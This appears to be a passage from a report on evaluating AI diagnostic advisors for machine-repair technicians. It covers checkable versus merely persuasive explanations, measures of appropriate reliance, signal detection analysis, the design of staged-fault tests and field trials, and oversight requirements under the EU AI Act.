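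The dispute over faithfulness matters less to a technician than it may seem. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions, because people need to know whether the answer is right. An advisor may identify the pump as the likely fault for a bad reason and still correctly predict how a worn pump would affect the flow. Faithfulness does matter to a maker trying to find out why the advisor goes wrong, and to a technician who wants to count its agreement as a second opinion. The reasoning record therefore belongs in the maker's logs more than in the message to the technician.

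### Real citations that don't support the claim

A citation to a real page that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented page number, which a reader can expose by looking it up. Liu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that AI search engines often made statements that their sources didn't support.

This can happen because retrieval usually selects passages that resemble the question, and a passage can resemble it without supporting the answer. Suppose the advisor cites a document for its claim that the filter is clogged. The document may be real and still fall short in several ways:

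- The manual page describes last year's version of the machine.
- The page lists a clogged filter as a possible cause of overheating, which is true of every such machine and doesn't show that this filter is clogged.
- The page recommends a new filter only if the pressure drop exceeds a limit, and the advisor has left out the condition.
- The past work order records that someone replaced the filter, but not whether the machine then ran cool.

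Designers can't rely on the advisor to spot a bad document. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), language models judged sources by how their methods were presented and trusted those with impossible statistics about as much as those with valid ones. Extra reasoning didn't correct this.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that citations can also make an answer seem more authoritative, even if nobody opens them. An advisor should therefore quote the sentence it relies on and state which machines the document covers. Reading one quoted sentence takes far less effort than finding it in a manual, and the maze results suggest that people check more when checking is easy.

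### A test for a useful reason

A useful reason names an observation that would come out differently if the diagnosis were wrong. Its strength depends on the ratio

P(observation, if the diagnosis is right) / P(observation, if the diagnosis is wrong).

If the ratio is 1, the observation gives no reason to prefer this diagnosis, however well it fits.

Of these two messages about the overheating machine, the first would pass the test and the second would fail it. The thermometer has already given a hot reading, and we assume the machine has a pressure gauge on each side of the filter.

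| Message | Text |
|---|---|
| Persuasive | "The filter is clogged. A clogged filter restricts the coolant, so heat builds up in the machine. The thermometer confirms that the machine is hot, and the service manual lists a clogged filter as a cause of overheating." |
| Checkable | "Likeliest cause: clogged filter (48%). If so, coolant pressure will be normal before the filter and low after it. If the pump is worn instead, pressure will be low on both sides. Read both gauges first." |

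Every reason in the persuasive message would be just as true if the pump were worn. The technician could confirm all of them without changing the three-to-two odds between the filter and the pump. The message contains evidence, a causal account and a source, so it may well seem better supported than the checkable message.

The checkable message gives the technician a test that could show it is wrong. Suppose a pressure drop across the filter occurs in 90% of machines with a clogged filter and 5% of those with another fault. If the technician finds the drop, the chance of a clogged filter rises from 48% to 94%. If there is no drop, the chance falls to 9%.

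Technicians can't check every good reason at the machine. For example, if worn pumps cause half of all overheating in machines of this age, that is a reason to suspect the pump. The advisor should still mention it, but as a reason to test the pump rather than replace it.

A checkable reason can also mislead. The advisor may be wrong about what a worn pump does to the gauges, so it helps to quote the normal pressures from the manual. A kinked hose just after the filter might produce the same low reading as a clogged filter. If no available reading would distinguish between the remaining causes, the advisor should tell the technician so instead of offering general facts about filters.

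Nobody seems to have compared how technicians respond to these two kinds of message. The maze and factory experiments indirectly support the checkable kind, as does the bearing experiment in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*. In the bearing experiment, language models were less likely to accept wrong advice when they had information about what to expect from each fault.

### Time and attention

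A technician with a stopped production line may not have time to read an advisor's reasons, and some evidence suggests that reasons add time and effort. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a system that automatically steers ships away from collisions liked explanations that compared the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, but reported a higher workload. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare wrong answer increased the average time per question from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes.

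But a useful reason can be short. The checkable message above is two words shorter than the persuasive one, and the heatmaps in the factory took no extra time. Reading two gauges takes about a minute, while fitting a filter takes ten minutes and has a 52% chance of being wasted. That is an average loss of just over five minutes, so the gauges are worth reading even when the part is cheap.

The advisor can show the rest of its reasons on request. Cho and Lee's proposed control-room display has three levels, from the main result to the details of individual variables. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident-investigation tool that records the evidence, competing hypotheses, conflicts and next checks. A technician whose first test fails could use such a record to decide what to try next.

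Most people won't open the details, though, as the 189 people who never clicked on a source suggest. So the observation that could disprove the diagnosis has to be in the part everyone sees. The full list of readings, the manual page and the weaker candidates can go behind a button.

### Asking for the technician's view first

An advisor can also ask what the technician thinks before showing its own diagnosis and reasons. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation before forming a view may anchor on it. Asking first resembles critiquing, except that the advisor still gives its own diagnosis afterwards.

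Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as making them wait for it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures reduced reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A maker who chooses a design by customer satisfaction may therefore reject the one that works best.

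Nobody seems to have tested asking first with technicians repairing real machines. Like critiquing, it is probably too slow for routine faults and makes more sense before an expensive or dangerous repair. The advisor could then ask, "What do you suspect, and what have you measured?" The software would withhold the technician's suspicion from the language model until the model had ranked the causes itself.

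## What evidence would justify relying on an advisor

Suppose a workshop manager wants to let technicians order a 2,000-euro pump whenever the advisor identifies the pump as the fault, without running the flow test first. The advisor's maker cites a high benchmark score, and the technicians like the tool, but neither fact establishes how often these technicians would replace the right part when using it.

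*Warranted reliance* is reliance justified by evidence about a particular advisor, its users and the kind of fault being diagnosed. Evidence could justify following the advisor's recommendation to order a pump for one model of machine but not for its successor, or when the user is an experienced technician but not an apprentice. How much evidence is needed also depends on the cost of a mistake, which is much lower for a filter than for a gearbox.

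### Trust, satisfaction, usage and benchmark scores

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even a perfect measure of how often people follow advice wouldn't show whether the advice they follow is correct.

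Few studies objectively measure whether people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) screened 729 search results and found 22 such papers, 20 of which tested novices.

User satisfaction is also a poor substitute for measured performance. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 people, mostly engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support. In one scenario, the group with paper procedures rated them 4.57 out of 7 on average, while the group with on-screen procedures and AI suggestions rated their procedures 3.98. These ratings show how well supported people felt, not which group controlled the plant better.

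High usage, such as Bobcat's figure of 600 technicians a day, doesn't show that the diagnoses are right either.

Benchmarks measure what an AI can do by itself. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* describes three industrial ones. AssetOpsBench tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks in equipment operation and maintenance. FactoryBench tests how well models understand data from industrial robots, including causes and effects. FailureSensorIQ tests whether models know which sensors reveal which faults. None of these scores shows whether a technician would act on a right answer or catch a wrong one, or whether the machine would work afterwards. A high score therefore only justifies testing the advisor further, though a low score can be a good reason to reject it.

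### Two rates that describe reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's advice, and then asking for a final answer. They calculate two rates:

- **Taking correct advice:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share where the person switched to the right answer.
- **Keeping a correct answer:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share where the person kept the right answer.

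Suppose a technician diagnoses 100 staged faults. In 30 of them, the technician is wrong at first and the advisor is right. The technician switches to the advisor's diagnosis in 18 of these, so the first rate is 18/30, or 60%. In another ten, the technician is right at first and the advisor is wrong. The technician keeps the original diagnosis in seven, so the second rate is 70%. Cases where the two agree at the start count towards neither rate, because a technician who already suspected the pump hasn't relied on an advisor that also names it.

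Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. When advice came without explanations, people took correct advice in only 29.6% of cases and kept a correct answer in 71.9%. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten datasets from medicine, misinformation and other fields, though none involved equipment. People took correct advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and kept a correct answer in 80%.

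These people gave up their own answers too rarely, whereas most of the students in the first AutoCAMS experiment accepted the aid's false diagnosis, possibly because they saw it before forming their own. If so, asking technicians for a first answer makes them less likely to follow the advisor, which is the behavior being measured. A maker should therefore also test some technicians without asking for a first answer, if that is how they will use the advisor at work.

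Relying on an advisor can be warranted even if the person with advice does no better than the AI alone. If an advisor is right 97% of the time and nobody can tell which diagnoses are wrong, the best policy is to follow all of them, which only matches the advisor's own accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. That is a useful target but too strict as a definition of warranted reliance.

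### Better judgement or just more suspicion

In this example, the advisor is right in 80 of 100 cases, and technicians working alone are right in 60%. Technicians accept 95% of the advisor's correct diagnoses and 75% of its wrong ones. When they reject a diagnosis, they find the fault themselves 60% of the time.

| Advisor's diagnosis | Technician's response | Cases | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
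| Right | Accepts | 76 | 76 |
| Right | Rejects | 4 | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Accepts | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 100 | 81.4 |

Their joint performance is 81.4%, only slightly better than the advisor's 80%. If they accepted just 25% of the wrong diagnoses, it would rise to 87.4%.

A workshop might try to get there by telling technicians to be more critical. Whether this works depends on the difference between telling right advice from wrong and being generally suspicious, which *signal detection theory* separates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI work. Let *H* be the share of wrong diagnoses that technicians reject and *F* the share of right ones they reject. Then

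sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. *Sensitivity* is how well technicians tell wrong advice from right. The *criterion* is how much evidence they need before they reject a diagnosis, so a lower criterion means more suspicion.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion | Faults found |
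|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.16 | 81.4% |
| More suspicious | 75% | 38% | 0.97 | −0.19 | 76.7% |
| Better at telling them apart | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 | 87.4% |

Technicians who only become more suspicious reject so much right advice that they do worse than the advisor alone. The technicians at the starting point accept three quarters of the wrong advice, but they are already about as suspicious as they should be. With their sensitivity, no other criterion would raise the result noticeably above 81.4%. To do better, they need evidence that helps them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, such as a pressure reading that would differ if the diagnosis were wrong.

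This assumes that every unsolved fault is equally harmful. If acting on wrong advice could wreck the machine, more suspicion would be worthwhile even though it would mean finding fewer faults.

A single score can hide such differences. Technicians who rejected 38% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice would also find 81.4% of the faults, but they would act on about 12 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases instead of 15. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement scores can conceal a change in the evidence people require. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined reliance score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). A maker should therefore report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

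### Are people with AI better than the AI alone?

The largest reviews of human-AI combinations suggest that a result like 81.4%, better than both the technician and the advisor alone, is unusual when the AI is the stronger partner. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments using *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread between individual results.

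People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination fell further short when the AI was the stronger partner (*g* = −0.54), but it beat both when people were stronger (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same design for several tasks. When judging hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

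The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026). They used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The newer experiments are almost entirely different from the earlier ones, so newer AI doesn't seem to have removed the problem.

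The average doesn't predict the result in a particular workshop, because results varied enormously between experiments. The update also relies on AI agents to extract the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples. But the update still gives a maker good reason not to assume that a technician will improve on a strong advisor. In the worked example, technicians who rejected 10% of correct advice instead of 5% would find 79.8% of the faults, slightly fewer than the advisor alone.

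In a workshop, "the AI alone" means a technician who carries out every recommendation without question. An employer could adopt this policy, so the comparison should include it.

The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That is only an association, but such a division fits repair work, where the advisor can rank the causes and the technician can test the machine.

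### A sequence of tests

No single test can justify relying on an advisor. A sensible order starts with tests that are cheap and can't damage a customer's machine.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults withheld from development, including new ones | How often the diagnosis is right | What technicians do with it |
| Comparison with the strongest component alone | Whether combining the components helps | Whether technicians can use the result |
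| Staged faults with right, wrong and missing advice | How advice changes diagnosis and repair | Rare harms and effects of long use |
| Field trial | Whether repairs improve in ordinary work | Exactly why they improve, or the rate of very rare harms |
| Unaided retest after months of use | Whether technicians have lost skill | How later versions will affect them |
| Retest after each model update | Whether the earlier evidence still holds | Effects that appear only after long use |

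The maker should select the withheld faults by date as well as at random. A random selection will contain near copies of the cases used in development, whereas cases from after a pump redesign show how the advisor handles something new. The advisor should receive only what the technician knew before the repair, since completed work orders often contain the diagnosis. The maker should report results for new faults separately, usually with a wide margin of error. If the advisor gets seven of ten right, its true accuracy on such faults could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

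Advisors need to be compared with their strongest component because a weaker baseline can make them look better than they are. In the chemical plant study in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, language models did better when given a specialist model's diagnoses, but still worse than the specialist model alone.

### Staged faults and wrong advice

A *staged fault* is one that experimenters have planted, so they know its true cause. Technicians should diagnose some staged faults with correct advice from the advisor, some with wrong advice, and some where the advisor gives no diagnosis. Other technicians should diagnose the same faults with only their usual manuals and instruments. Without this second group, the maker can't tell whether the advisor helps more than a good manual would.

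The wrong diagnoses should be real mistakes that the advisor made on the withheld faults, because mistakes invented by an experimenter may be too easy to catch. Wrong diagnoses also shouldn't be too frequent. Half of the advice in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was wrong, although their AI was normally right 86% of the time. People who judge hotel reviews get no feedback, but technicians find out when a machine still overheats, and would soon distrust an advisor that was wrong half the time.

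Evaluating a chat assistant requires recording more than whether the technician accepted its answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that someone may agree with a model's argument but not follow its recommendation, or the reverse, and that an early suggestion can influence later decisions in the same conversation. They recommend planting errors, recording whether people check the answers, and measuring the outcome. For repairs, this means recording each test the technician ran, each part they replaced, and whether the machine then worked.

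The maker could use the same staged faults to compare ways of using the AI. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person decides if they disagree. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In a workshop, a flow test could sometimes settle the disagreement instead. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the advice directly kept their correct answer 80% of the time. Ordinary advice could therefore be safer where wrong diagnoses are especially dangerous.

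Hands-on trials matter because good information doesn't guarantee good work. The best recent example comes from biology, so it is only an analogy for repair. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The help may still have been useful, because a trial with two groups of about 77 can reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 percentage points when half the people in one group complete a task. The models also date from mid-2025, and trained technicians might make better use of advice than novices did.

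### Three control-room studies

Experiments in simulated control rooms are closer to industrial diagnosis, but most don't give participants wrong advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested 47 chemical engineering graduate students on the simulated formaldehyde plant from Amazu and colleagues' study. All the students had on-screen procedures, and one of the two groups also had an AI system that named the cause of a developing problem, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and recommended control settings.

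The students with the AI reacted and recovered faster, their actions were closer to those in the operating manual, and they reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups, and the students with the AI scored lower on situational awareness, their understanding of what was happening in the plant. An evaluation that measured only speed would have missed the similar consequences and the lower awareness.

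Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's control settings as optimal, so their comparison shows some benefits of good advice but not how operators would respond to bad advice. The lower situational awareness is a reason to test that next, since operators who understand less about the plant may find it harder to notice a mistake.

In the same study, participants more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the procedures, while the least experienced favoured the AI's suggestions. This pattern comes from a handful of people, but if it holds more widely, results from students would overestimate how often experienced operators follow the advisor.

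Researchers in this field have long used staged faults. The Nordic Liaison Committee for Atomic Energy's *Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems* (1985) describes a small simulator of a pressurised-water reactor into which researchers could introduce various faults. Users had to identify the state of the plant from displays of mass and energy flows instead of the usual diagrams of pipes and pumps. With suitable training and practice, they learned to find and use the information in these displays.

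That result shows that people can learn an unfamiliar display, but not that they would diagnose faults better with it. The Nordic team also warned against comparing its simulator with the full-scale ones used for training. A small simulator is a cheap way to reject bad designs, but relying on a design requires tests closer to the real job.

### How many wrong diagnoses a test needs

Suppose a maker wants to show that technicians accept fewer than 5% of the advisor's wrong diagnoses. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that technicians would accept none of *n* independent wrong diagnoses would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the maker therefore needs to test at least 59 wrong diagnoses and find that technicians accept none of them.

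| Claim about wrong advice | Cases needed with no acceptance | Cases needed if one acceptance occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians accept less than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Technicians accept less than 1% | 299 | 473 |

Waiting for these cases in ordinary work would take a long time. An advisor that is wrong 3% of the time makes 59 mistakes in about 2,000 diagnoses, and someone would have to identify all of them. Staging faults is quicker but still costly. If one diagnosis in ten is wrong, which keeps the test fairly realistic, it takes 590 staged faults to get 59 wrong diagnoses. At an hour per fault and 60 euros an hour, the technicians' time alone costs 35,400 euros.

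The tests would cost about as much as 18 pumps replaced unnecessarily. A small workshop could never justify that expense, but a maker whose advisor serves hundreds of dealers easily could. Makers should run these tests and publish the results in enough detail for a workshop to judge whether its machines and technicians are similar to those tested.

The 59 cases also have to be varied. If six technicians each see the same ten mistakes, one unusually careful person could account for ten of the results, and the test would not cover other kinds of mistake.

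Judging by the experiments so far, few advisors are likely to meet a 5% limit, but relying on one that doesn't can sometimes be justified. If technicians accept about a quarter of wrong diagnoses, roughly 72 cases are enough to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. The workshop can then decide which repairs to allow based on the advisor's diagnosis alone and which require testing the machine first.

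### Finding out what was really wrong

All of these figures depend on knowing the true cause of each fault. Experimenters know it for staged faults, but for real repairs the work order often records only which part the technician replaced.

Suppose the records show 100 pump replacements, but only 70 of those pumps were faulty. An advisor that names the pump every time would agree with all 100 records but be right about 70 machines. A perfect advisor would agree with 70 records and appear to be wrong about the other 30. A maker that chose the advisor with the higher agreement would choose the worse one.

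More records of the same kind wouldn't help. The maker needs better evidence on at least some repairs:

- A bench test of the removed part can show whether it was faulty.
- Replacing one part at a time makes it easier to tell which one mattered.
- A follow-up after several weeks can reveal faults that came back.

None of these is conclusive. A faulty connector may pass a bench test after removal because it fails only when hot. A machine may run normally only because the customer used it less that month. When the evidence conflicts, the case should be labelled "cause unknown", and the advisor's maker should report how many cases received that label. Leaving these cases out would probably make the advisor look better than it is, because the hardest faults are the most likely to stay unexplained.

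Bench-testing every removed part would cost too much, but a random sample is enough to estimate the error rate in the records. The sample has to include repairs that seemed successful, or the maker will miss the good pumps that technicians replaced along with a faulty part.

### Field trials

A field trial compares, during ordinary work, technicians who have the advisor with similar technicians who don't. It should record verified repairs, repeat visits for the same symptom, replaced parts that weren't faulty, time, and any damage or injury. Time should run from the customer's report to a verified repair, because a ticket may be closed as soon as the machine restarts.

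Workshops that volunteer first are probably keener and better organised than the others, so the maker should choose at random which workshops receive the advisor first. Choosing individual technicians at random is less reliable, because a technician with the advisor may pass its suggestions to a colleague without it.

Useful improvements can be too small to detect without a large trial. If the advisor cut repeat visits from 10% of jobs to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole workshops, rather than individual jobs, to each group raises that number, because jobs in the same workshop resemble each other. A large dealer network could still complete enough jobs within weeks, but would then have to wait to see which ones led to repeat visits.

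Serious damage is harder to measure. Even if a trial of 1,000 jobs causes none, the true rate could be as high as about one in 330 jobs. The maker therefore has to combine the trial results with staged tests of dangerous faults, preferably in a simulator, and require a physical check before any repair that could injure someone.

### Months of use and new versions

A field trial can make an advisor look good while technicians lose the ability to work without it. To detect this, the maker can test technicians on staged faults without the advisor, before the trial and again some months later. The group that never had the advisor needs the same tests because technicians usually improve with experience. Those with the advisor may have improved, but less than they would have without it.

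There is little evidence on whether working with AI helps or harms learning and the retention of skills. The Berlin students kept their diagnostic skill for a few hours, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates for 2026 don't answer the question.

Model updates create a different problem, because technicians learn where an advisor tends to go wrong and an update can change that. In the earlier example, technicians who rejected 75% of wrong advice found 87.4% of the faults. Suppose an update raises the advisor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but its remaining mistakes are unfamiliar, and technicians now reject only 25% of them. If they still accept 95% of its right advice, together they find 85.6% of the faults, fewer than before the update.

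After every update, a maker should therefore repeat the tests on withheld faults and have technicians diagnose a smaller set of staged faults. Recording the advisor's version with every diagnosis makes it possible to link a rise in repeat visits to a particular update. The maker also needs a way to return to the previous version, which isn't always possible when it rents a model from another company.

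### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses, as Berger and colleagues note. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias.

An advisor that only helps a dealer's technicians find faults may well fall outside the high-risk category, but one that serves as a safety component in a machine or an electricity network is much more likely to be included. As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in products already covered by certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so makers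 need to check the timetable for their own product.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a second edition of its machine learning guidance for applicants, which is not binding. The guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works with a person as a team. The evidence applicants are expected to provide depends on the AI's role and on how serious a failure would be.

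Article 14 doesn't set a maximum rate at which people may accept wrong advice. A maker could add an override button and a warning about automation bias without measuring whether technicians catch the advisor's mistakes. Skitka found that a reminder to verify had no effect, which is a reason to measure whether technicians catch them.
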